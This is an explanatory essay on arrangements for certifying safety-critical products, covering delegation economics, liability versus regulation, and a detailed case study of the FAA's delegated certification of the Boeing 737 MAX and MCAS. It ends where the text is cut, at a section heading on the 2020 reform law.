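# Who certifies safety-critical releases: self-certification, delegation to the developer, and certification kept by the regulator

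## Who signs a safety certificate, and why it matters

A safety certificate is a formal statement, with legal effect, that a product or organization meets a specified safety requirement. In the United States and the European Union, nobody may sell a new airliner, car or pacemaker without such a statement. The law also determines who may make it, and these rules differ widely between countries and industries, sometimes for the same product.

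There are four main arrangements. Under self-certification, the developer declares that its product complies, and nobody else approves it before release. American carmakers certify their own cars this way. Under delegation, the regulator authorizes someone else, often the developer's own staff, to make findings or issue certificates on its behalf, and it can withdraw that authority. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Under third-party certification, an outside body, usually private and often paid by the applicant, certifies the product. Europe's "notified bodies", which assess medical devices, are an example. Under retention, the regulator makes the decision itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does when it decides whether a high-risk medical device may go on sale.

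Choosing who certifies a new product is hard because the people who know it best are nearly always the people who built it, and they make money only if it ships. Companies that build frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) now face this choice for their releases, as do governments that want a say in them.

### Four jobs behind one signature

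People arguing over who should certify a product tend to treat four jobs as one. For a car's brakes, someone has to write the standard, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed. Someone has to produce the evidence by driving the car on a track and recording the distances. Someone has to judge that evidence, checking whether the track was dry, whether the test car matched the cars customers will get, and whether the distances meet the standard. The fourth job is signing the certificate.

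Most of the skill in certification goes into judging whether the product meets each requirement. Engineers call a judgment that it does a "finding of compliance", and the certificate for a complicated product rests on many such findings. The person who signs the certificate may have little left to decide by then.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) draws part of this distinction with three terms. The applicant controls the product and wants the certificate, the assessor checks the product against the criteria, and the certifier issues the certificate. In the paper's example, a corporation develops an AI system, an independent consulting firm assesses it, and a government agency certifies it. One party can hold several roles, and when the applicant is also the certifier, the result is self-certification.

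| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Produces the evidence | Judges the evidence | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Usually the regulator | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Delegation | Regulator | Mostly the developer | The delegate, often the developer's own staff | The delegate or the regulator |
| Third-party certification | Legislature, regulator or standards body | Mostly the developer | Outside certifier | Outside certifier |
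| Retention | Regulator | Mostly the developer | Regulator | Regulator |

The evidence column hardly changes from row to row. Even regulators that sign certificates themselves usually work from tests that the developer designed, ran and wrote up, because the developer has the prototypes, test rigs and engineers, and has to run most of the tests anyway to build the product. To repeat them all, a regulator would need something close to a second engineering department for every firm it oversees. A regulator that keeps certification therefore mostly keeps the last two jobs. It may ask for more tests, watch some, or run a few of its own, but it starts from the developer's file.

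Drawing on management research into certification, Cihon and colleagues recommend that qualified independent assessors gather their own evidence, because an applicant can mislead an assessor who sees only the applicant's documents. They also want assessment to continue after the certificate is issued, so that the certificate stays current. Few arrangements fully meet either condition, and changing who signs the certificate does nothing by itself to meet them.

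### What the developer knows and what it wants

The choice of who certifies a release involves two opposing considerations, which usually apply to the same people. The first is information asymmetry: the developer knows more about the product's risks than the regulator does, which is a reason to let the developer judge safety. The second is conflict of interest: a developer that judges its own product gains from a favorable judgment, which is a reason to have someone else do it. For example, the engineer who designed the brakes knows best how they fail, but her employer loses money for every month she spends studying those failures.

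How severe the information asymmetry is depends on what the regulator wants to know. Cihon and colleagues borrow two terms for attributes that outsiders struggle to verify. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes", such as whether an AI system stays secure against rare threats, only by watching for a long time or at great expense. They cannot detect "Potemkin attributes", such as whether the developer tested the system rigorously before release, because only people with inside information can see them. Cihon and colleagues see certification as a remedy for both problems, since a certifier can collect data that no single customer could, or inspect the firm from inside.

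Certification works only if the certificates are accurate. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways a program can fail. First, the certifier can pass a product that misses the criteria or refuse one that meets them. Second, the criteria may not ensure safety even when a product meets all of them. Choosing a different signatory can help with the first problem but not the second, which whoever wrote the standard would have to fix.

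There is some evidence that certification can reflect how firms actually behave. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified firms were more likely to have the required practices in place, and that firms with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, and well-run firms may simply be more willing to apply. Cihon and colleagues also accept that self-certification creates a conflict of interest, and add that audits and liability can sometimes deal with it.

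Outside certifiers have interests too. A private certifier that depends on applicants' fees has a reason to keep applicants happy. A regulator's officials have no sales to protect, but the public will blame them if a product they approved causes a disaster, and will rarely notice if they delay a good product for a year. This probably makes officials too cautious.

### When to leave the decision with the party that knows

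In economists' standard model of this tension, a principal (here the regulator) has to choose an action, and an agent (here the developer) knows better which action is right but wants something slightly different. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that the principal does better to hand over the decision than to keep it and ask the agent for advice, as long as their interests don't differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty.

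Ottaviani (2000) sets out the simplest version in full in *The Economics of Advice*, and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the right decision is a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It can be read as how freely a product should be released, from 0 (keep it in the laboratory) to 1 (sell it to everyone without conditions). The developer knows x, but the regulator knows only the range. If the actual decision is a, the regulator's loss is the squared error, (a − x)². The developer would like the decision to be x + b, where b is its bias toward a freer release.

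If the regulator delegates, the developer always picks x + b, and the loss is b². If the regulator decides without information, its best choice is the midpoint, 1/2, and its average loss is the variance of x, which is 1/12. Delegation therefore gives the smaller average loss when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.29.

The developer can want a release more permissive by over a quarter of the scale, and the regulator still loses less by letting it choose than by guessing. This tolerance is large because the scale covers the full range of what the regulator doesn't know. In general, with squared-error loss, delegation beats an uninformed decision when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the regulator's uncertainty. A regulator that already knows the answer to within a tenth of the scale should accept much less bias, about 0.03.

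In practice, regulators ask the developer for information instead of guessing. Suppose the regulator keeps the decision and the developer sends a report that takes no effort to write and that nobody can check, which economists call "cheap talk". If the regulator took each report at face value, the developer would add b to it. The regulator knows this, so only coarse reports can be believable. With b = 0.1, the most informative arrangement that neither side would want to depart from has two messages, "x is below 0.3" and "x is above 0.3", and the regulator answers them with 0.15 and 0.65. (A developer whose x is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two answers, so it has no reason to misreport.) The regulator's average loss is then about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it guessed and 0.010 if it delegated.

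Advice helps the regulator, but Ottaviani shows that in this model the regulator would lose less by delegating whenever the developer's reports carry any information. Once b reaches 1/4, the reports carry no information, but delegation still beats the regulator's guess for b between 1/4 and 0.29. The economists Foerster and Habermacher describe Dessein's trade-off as one between losing information and losing control. Delegation uses everything the developer knows but adds a constant bias to the decision, while relying on advice removes that bias but loses most of the detail.

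Delegation works only if the regulator can credibly commit not to overrule the developer. Once the developer has chosen x + b, the regulator could work out x and overrule the choice. A developer that expects this will choose differently, and the two are back to cheap talk. Dessein finds that even a right of veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Regulators who delegate seldom promise never to interfere, though the power to withdraw a delegate's authority after bad conduct differs from a veto over each decision.

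A regulator can do better than plain delegation by setting a ceiling on what the developer may choose. Ottaviani, following earlier work by Bengt Holmström, lets the developer choose anything up to 1 − b, which reduces the regulator's loss from b² to b² − (4/3)b³. The improvement is slight when b = 0.1, from 0.0100 to 0.0087, but much larger when b = 0.3. Plain delegation then gives a loss of 0.090, which is worse than guessing, while delegation under a ceiling gives 0.054 and remains better than guessing until b reaches 1/2. To set the ceiling, the regulator needs to know roughly how biased the developer is, but doesn't need to know anything about the particular product.

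This may not fully carry over to real certificates, because the case against advice depends partly on the smooth scale. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that when the possible decisions do not form a continuum, a small misalignment may give the principal no reason to override the agent's suggestion, and then taking advice can work as well as delegating. It also notes that advice can collapse, because a principal who expects uninformative reports ignores them, and an agent who expects to be ignored does not bother to find anything out.

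Certification is often a yes-or-no decision, which makes the developer's advice less useful if the developer wants a yes whatever the truth is. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of his game theory course at MIT, gives this as a case in which no message can carry information. He also distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable evidence, which seems to be the most important gap between the model and practice. A regulator that can check test records or repeat a test doesn't have to rely on the developer's word, and the case for keeping the decision gets stronger with every claim it can verify.

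### A worked example

The squared-error model also treats decisions that are too strict and decisions that are too lax as equally bad, which is a poor fit for products that can kill people. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real industry.

Releasing a product brings a gain of 10, all of which goes to the developer. The expected harm to the public is 1 for the 90% of products that are good and 50 for the 10% that are bad, so releasing a good product is worth 9 to society and releasing a bad one is worth −40. Only the developer can tell which products are good.

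| Who decides | What happens | Net social value per product |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that bears a tenth of the harm | It releases everything | 4.1 |
| A regulator with an imperfect test | It stops most bad products and some good ones | 5.49 |
| A developer that bears more than a fifth of the harm | It releases only the good products | 8.1 |

In this example, 90% of products are good and worth 9 each to society, while each bad one does 50 in harm and earns the developer 10, for a net loss of 40. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm expects to pay 5 for a bad product and gain 10, so it releases the product. Society then gets an average of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 4.1 per product. The regulator's test catches 80% of bad products, wrongly stops 10% of good ones and costs 1 per product. With the test, society gets 5.49, which is 7.29 from good products that pass, minus 0.8 from bad ones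 that slip through and 1 for the test. If the developer bears more than a fifth of the harm, a bad product costs it more than the 10 it would earn, so it holds bad products back voluntarily and society gets the full 8.1.

Liability works better than testing here because it makes use of what the developer knows about the product, while the regulator has to rely on a test. But liability only deters a bad release above a threshold. Raising the developer's share from 10% to 19% has no effect because releasing a bad product is still profitable, while raising it from 19% to 21% makes the release unprofitable. If there were many grades of product instead of two, the effect would be more gradual, but small increases would still fail to deter the release of the worst products.

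The regulator's result depends on the share of bad products its test catches. With the other numbers fixed, a test that catches fewer than about 45% of them leaves society worse off than no review at all, because the public pays for the test and loses the good products it stops, and catching so few bad products doesn't make up for that. Even if the test caught every bad product, the regulator's result would be only 6.29.

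Delay raises the cost of reviewing each product. If that cost, including waiting, were 2.4 instead of the example's 1, the regulator's review would have no advantage over free release. The same would be true if the regulator wrongly stopped 28% of good products. Missed bad products account for only 0.8 of the 2.61 gap between the regulator and the best outcome. The rest comes from stopped good products and the cost of the review, the losses that get the least attention after an accident.

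### When the developer cannot pay, or does not know

The developer's share of the harm depends on several things that lawmakers only partly control, although the example assumes they can set it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between making firms pay after an accident and directing them before one: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Running costs favor liability in one respect, because courts have to act only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to examine products whether or not they would ever have hurt anyone.

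*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines the first three in a formula. A firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, and y is everything the firm owns. A firm with y smaller than h cares only about losing y. In the terms of the worked example, the developer's share of the harm is q · min{h, y} / h.

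This means a developer can easily end up bearing only a small share of the harm without anyone intending it. Suppose the expected harm of 50 comes from a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster that costs 5,000, and the developer is worth 500. Even if the law makes it liable for all the harm and victims are certain to sue, it can lose at most 500. Its expected payment is therefore 5, a tenth of the expected harm, and it releases everything. Shavell lists this in a later survey as the "judgment-proof problem". The problem gets worse as the possible disaster gets larger relative to the firm, so liability is weakest for the products that people most want certified.

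Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it has to set one standard for all. In his numerical example, that harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. This suits a firm in the middle of the range, but it is too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones. Liability alone does better than this standard if firms own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued, or own $70,000 and face a 65% chance. The standard does better if they own $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

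Using both regulation and liability is usually best. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the regulator can lower the standard from $86.12 to $70, because the threat of a lawsuit leads all but the safest firms to exceed it anyway. If they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so it stays at $86.12. The standard acts as a floor, which is a reason not to let a certificate shield its holder from lawsuits. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, complying with regulation does not give immunity.

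Courts also make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that these errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and that this risk discourages firms from entering a market or innovating. Society may then do better to learn something about firms' risks in advance and set safety standards accordingly. In the worked example, a developer that feared paying more than 10 for a harmless product would keep it off the market.

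More seriously, the example assumes that the developer knows which of its products are bad. A developer that does not know can only judge by the average product, which has an expected harm of 5.9 against a gain of 10. It therefore releases everything, even if it is liable for all of the harm, and society gets 4.1. The regulator's test still yields 5.49, which makes it the best of the three options.

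Ottaviani gets a similar effect in the delegation model. If the developer knows the right answer only with probability t, and otherwise gets pure noise, the bias at which delegation stops beating a guess falls from 0.29 to 0.29 times t. In his model the developer also tends to learn less than would be best for both parties, because it pays for the research while the regulator shares in the benefit. Shavell considers risks that the regulator understands but firms underestimate, for instance because judging them takes epidemiological expertise. He finds that regulation becomes more attractive relative to liability as the firms' error grows. Both sides may well know little about a new technology, in which case the side that can run the more informative test has the better claim to decide.

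The example also assumes that the regulator's skill stays at 80%. A regulator that works from the developer's evidence, learns the technology from the developer's engineers and cannot match their salaries may become less skilled over time. In the extreme case, it approves whatever the developer recommends, and Ottaviani observes that a principal who follows advice literally has in effect delegated the decision. Partial dependence causes a separate problem. Ottaviani considers an adviser who cannot tell which listeners correct for its bias and which take its word. If half of them take its word, the adviser overstates by twice its true bias, and the trusting listeners lose four times as much as they would have under open delegation. A regulator in that position still signs the certificates, and the public cannot easily see that the test behind them catches less than it used to.

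## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flight-control system approved under delegation

The FAA let Boeing's own staff do most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and approved the design in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

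The history of the approval partly supports the many people who blamed delegation, but the FAA itself kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years.

### How the FAA delegated its work to Boeing

The FAA approves the design of a new airliner by issuing a type certificate. Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 44702(d)) allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites the FAA's limited staff and the manufacturer's knowledge of its product as reasons for delegating. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

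Before 2005, the FAA relied heavily on individual engineers, many of them on a manufacturer's payroll. It approved these engineers itself and assigned FAA advisers to supervise them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorizes a company to do certification work through an internal unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general soon found that the new system had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who acted for it. Boeing therefore largely chose the members of its own unit and paid all of them.

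The FAA also moved to what it called "systems oversight", checking how the company's unit worked as a whole instead of supervising each engineer.

The FAA meant to delegate approval of the well-understood, low-risk parts of a design and retain approval of anything safety-critical or new. It divided the MAX program into about 90 certification plans and decided whether to delegate each one. It treated the MAX as a change to the 737 design it had first certified in 1967, so the plans covered only what Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected.

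Information from Boeing early in the program played a key role in the FAA's decision about which plans to keep rather than delegate, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) by the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Boeing therefore influenced how closely the FAA watched it.

The share of tasks the FAA delegated rose from 32% (28 of 87) in 2013 to 87% (79 of 91) by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, according to figures from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) that the House committee cites. The Special Committee gives a slightly different starting point, with 35 of 93 plans delegated and 58 kept.

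The Special Committee explains that the delegated share rose as the FAA gained confidence in the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the work. The rise is therefore not in itself a sign of laxity. Delegating more as confidence grows is a sensible way to use scarce engineers if that confidence rests on good information. If the information is poor, the regulator steps back when late design changes most need its attention.

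### Whether this was self-certification

The certification of the 737 MAX was legally delegation rather than self-certification, because the FAA chose which work to hand over to Boeing, had a duty to review it and issued the type certificate itself.

Critics point out that four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to inspector general figures that the House committee cites. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff sent the agency a report attacking its plans for delegation. The unions argued that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company under financial pressure will always make the right findings.

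Whether the 737 MAX's approval was delegation or self-certification in practice depends on how much the FAA itself reviewed, and the agency had few reviewers. The Senate Commerce Committee reports that 25 FAA engineers and technical project managers oversaw about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted for the agency, or 60 per overseer. The whole FAA office responsible for Boeing had 47 employees, according to the trade publication World of Aviation.

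In 2015, the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of ODA companies often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than problems that could lead to the loss of critical systems. The unions warned that the FAA's reorganization would cut its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and make the agency rely more on audits after the fact. They wrote that such audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature. An audit might also take place months or years after the finding it checked, when the aircraft was already carrying passengers.

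### MCAS from first design to approval

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on measurements of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time.

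In a November 2012 design memo, Boeing described the problem as a tendency to pitch up at high speed. That month, a Boeing test pilot tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator. He took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing also classed a reaction slower than 10 seconds as potentially catastrophic in its hazard assessments.

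The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found this result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no evidence that Boeing ever gave it to the FAA. Boeing told the committee that it had no obligation to share the documents. At least four members of Boeing's ODA unit knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

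In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, which the previous 737 already had. A member of the ODA unit agreed to this plan, and the committee has no evidence that the member told the FAA about it.

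The description mattered because the FAA examines safety-critical and new systems more closely. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a mistake that the FAA's acting head acknowledged in May 2019. In 2012, Boeing had considered a cockpit warning for MCAS failures, but it used the existing speed trim alert instead.

In December 2015, a unit member asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. It could, and Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that vulnerability.

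On March 30, 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the most important change to MCAS, a redesign that gave it more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Boeing needed the change to meet the FAA's requirements on how the aircraft behaves near a stall, when the wing loses lift. Boeing did not then reassess the system or analyze how one or more failures would affect it.

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who made the decision knew only about an earlier, weaker version of the system. They didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

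In June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to adjust the aircraft's balance during a test flight. A unit member raised concerns, including about faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, but that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. The unit member's concerns never reached the FAA.

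The FAA knew about MCAS. The Special Committee reports that both Boeing and the FAA tested it in certification flights. They also agreed that a malfunction would resemble "runaway stabilizer trim", a known fault in which the stabilizer moves when it should not, and which pilots are trained to handle with a checklist. FAA rules did not require anyone to test how MCAS would behave if a mechanical failure and a human error happened together. The safety case therefore depended on pilots reacting quickly and correctly to a malfunction in a system that their manual did not mention.

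### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, in a plane that a mechanic had just fitted with a reconditioned angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain didn't record that they had used the cutout switches.

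The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a new crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

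Three crews faced a false MCAS activation, and two lost control. The crew of the first Lion Air flight handled the malfunction, but it needed a third pilot who wasn't busy flying the aircraft. Its recovery suggests that it was not absurd for the FAA and Boeing to assume that pilots could handle a malfunction. Both captains who died had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience is not a very convincing explanation for the loss of control.

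### What went wrong

A conflict of interest explains much of this. Boeing wanted the FAA to let pilots move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million on Southwest's aircraft alone. Calling MCAS a new system would have made the FAA more likely to require the training.

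In 2016, during the most intense period of MAX certification, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA unit, who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

The FAA already knew the unit had a problem. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of enforcement cases, some of which involved unit members who had represented Boeing's interests when they were supposed to represent the FAA's. As part of the settlement, the FAA barred the holders of the unit's top two positions from advocating for the company. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two more cases, both involving allegations of undue pressure on unit members, as Fierce Electronics reported in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

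Such conflicts also arose outside Boeing. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to both prepare engines to pass certain tests and conduct those tests for the FAA.

But the survey doesn't show that pressure led any unit member to make a false finding about MCAS. The members who worked on it seem to have spotted real problems. One raised its reliance on a single sensor in 2015, and another raised faulty readings in 2016. They told Boeing colleagues, as engineers in any company would, but not the FAA, which they also worked for. The House committee concedes that staying silent didn't always break FAA rules, because unit members often had no duty to pass on what they knew. The conflict of interest did harm mainly by limiting what the FAA heard, and the FAA's own rules allowed that.

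Information about MCAS was not always shared within Boeing either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the 2016 redesign. He told the House committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

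If his account is right, one of the people with the authority to stop the redesign knew none of the facts that made it dangerous, though others in the company knew each of them. The superior knowledge that is supposed to justify delegation was spread among Boeing's engineers, and the manager who made this decision did not have it.

Fragmentation also has limits as an explanation. It is a suspiciously convenient defense for a senior manager, and it fits the 2016 redesign much better than the decisions about what to tell the FAA. The 2013 plan to play down MCAS was deliberate, and its purpose was written in the minutes.

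The FAA also had different offices handling aircraft design and pilot training, and they did not share enough information about MCAS. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also found that the FAA's certification guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to existing aircraft.

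It is less clear how much a lack of expertise contributed. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, told the Senate committee that the FAA lacked the technical ability to certify such complex systems, particularly where software and human behavior interact. The approval of MCAS fits his account, since the FAA accepted a poor assumption about how pilots would react. But the reviewers had not been told about the redesign, so even experts would have struggled to assess it.

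In other cases, FAA managers overruled engineers who were right. One engineer wanted a fireproof enclosure around the lithium-ion battery on Boeing's 787. The FAA certified the aircraft without one and grounded it in 2013 after battery fires. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, the agency then required a steel containment box like the one his colleague had proposed. The House committee describes similar disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

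Some FAA staff saw this as a wider problem. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety, and 54% thought that the FAA did not delegate appropriately. These opinions were gathered after two disasters, but they come from people who saw the system from inside. The responses suggest that hiring better engineers would have helped only if the FAA's managers had listened to those engineers.

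### The case for keeping delegation

The most prominent defense of delegation came from the Special Committee, five experts whom the US transportation secretary appointed after the crashes. In January 2020 they concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process and that the FAA had acted appropriately in deciding how involved to be in each part of it. They called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned that dismantling it could make flying less safe.

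Supporters of delegation had a serious argument. It was part of the system throughout the period when the air carrier fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. If the FAA had taken the work back, it would also have lost the knowledge of engineers it could not easily replace. The committee asked many experts whether the aircraft would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate instead of amending the old one. They all said no, because the extra work would have gone into re-examining parts that Boeing hadn't changed.

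The safety statistics are weaker evidence than they look. They cover US aviation, so they leave out the MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. They also start long before the ODA existed, so they can't show whether certification became more or less safe when the FAA moved from approving individual engineers to authorizing companies.

The committee's method also limits its conclusions. The committee describes its approach as collaborative, not investigatory, and it did not evaluate MCAS technically or investigate the accidents. It could judge whether people had followed the process, but it was poorly placed to discover what they had left out. It also describes MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system and points to that system's long safety record. Boeing's employees had settled on a similar description in 2013.

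The inspector general agrees that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The House committee acknowledges that both say they did, but argues that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, something is wrong with the rules. The committee's conclusion is the stronger one even if Boeing and the FAA did comply, because the process let a company redesign a flight-control system late in the program without making sure that the regulator understood the change.

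The Special Committee saw some of this. It recommended better analysis of human error, better communication between Boeing and the FAA, and clearer guidance on when unit members and FAA specialists should talk directly. It also wanted the FAA and industry to address undue pressure on unit members. The committee wanted to repair delegation, and its evidence supports the need for repair more strongly than it supports the claim that delegation had worked well on the MAX.

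### Would the FAA have caught MCAS by keeping the decision?

The FAA did keep approval of the flight control system, including MCAS, to some extent. The Special Committee writes that the FAA retained it "through the end of certification process", but the next sentence says that the FAA delegated the system to Boeing only after several years of review. The date of the handover is therefore unclear. If Boeing took over after March 2016, the FAA was still formally in charge of approving the system during the redesign. If Boeing took over earlier, the FAA had given up the decision before the most dangerous version of MCAS existed.

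In either case, the FAA didn't learn several of the most troubling facts, including the 2012 simulator test and the 2013 decision to play down MCAS, even though they dated from before the handover was complete. While the FAA kept approval authority, it relied on advice from a company with a strong interest in the outcome, which is a central problem in economic models of delegation. If the FAA had only kept the paperwork in its own hands until March 2017, it would probably still have certified the plane.

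Keeping certification at the FAA might have worked if the agency had also gathered its own evidence. The 2012 test required only a simulator, a pilot and a false activation of MCAS. If FAA staff had run the same test on the redesigned system, using ordinary airline pilots who knew nothing about MCAS, they would have had a good chance of seeing the problem. But they would first have had to realize that MCAS needed this test, and Boeing's description of the system made that less likely.

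The FAA could have required Boeing to disclose every test with a potentially catastrophic result and any safety concern raised by a unit member. It could also have automatically taken back a delegated plan whenever Boeing gave a system more power over the aircraft. Both rules would have been compatible with delegation, and they would probably have done more than changing who signed the approval. Congress adopted a related idea in its 2020 reform law, which stops the FAA from delegating work on critical design features until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behavior.

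A regulator can still make a bad decision when it has good evidence. The FAA itself granted an exception that let Boeing leave a modern crew alerting system off the MAX, because it accepted the company's argument that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

The FAA also had full control over whether to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, it let the MAX keep flying for more than four months. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

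A separate investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests the FAA ran while deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, evidence the FAA had lacked during the original certification.

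## How the FAA took certification back from Boeing and returned it

After the crashes, the FAA took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, one of the jobs it had delegated to Boeing. Unlike a type certificate, which covers a whole design, an airworthiness certificate approves a single aircraft, and Boeing can't deliver a new airliner without one. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and gave the authority back in full in July 2026.

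Boeing's ODA unit went on doing delegated design work after the FAA took back airworthiness certification. *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (Winkeler, Andrade and Oliveira, 2022) describes the unit as still at work on the 737 MAX and 777X. In 2020 it had 1,399 members, 1,004 of them in engineering. News coverage often blurs design and airworthiness certificates. The headline of Funk (2026), *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, can leave the mistaken impression that Boeing lost and then regained the power to approve its own designs.

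The FAA could hardly have done without them. It says its whole Aircraft Certification Service, which oversees nearly every civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the country, has just over 1,300 staff. The agency also rejects the word "self-certify", with some justification, because it can withdraw part of the unit's authority.

### What the FAA took back in 2019

Before issuing an airworthiness certificate, a unit member has to inspect the aircraft, record the results and review its certification data. The unit then sends the file to the FAA. The inspection is meant to show that the individual aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an FAA inspector would have passed a new MAX just as a Boeing employee did, and taking over the certificates earlier would not have prevented either crash.

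The FAA gave a more practical reason in its letter to Boeing of November 26, 2019. Boeing had kept building the MAX during the grounding but could not deliver any. Fortune (2019) cites an analyst's estimate that 386 new aircraft could be in storage by the end of the year. The FAA wrote that it hadn't considered such a backlog when it authorized Boeing employees to approve aircraft. The FAA (2021) later explained that its own staff would review each new MAX individually and in person.

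AIN (2019) quotes the conditions for returning the authority. Boeing needed "fully functional quality control and verification processes" and delivery processes that were just as functional and stable. Its compliance, design and production processes for the MAX also had to meet all regulatory standards and all the conditions for delegation. The FAA called these conditions a minimum and set no numerical thresholds for them. This left the agency free to ask for more but made it hard for anyone else to tell when Boeing had done enough.

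### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress addressed design approval in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), and much of the law appears to respond to what went wrong with MCAS.

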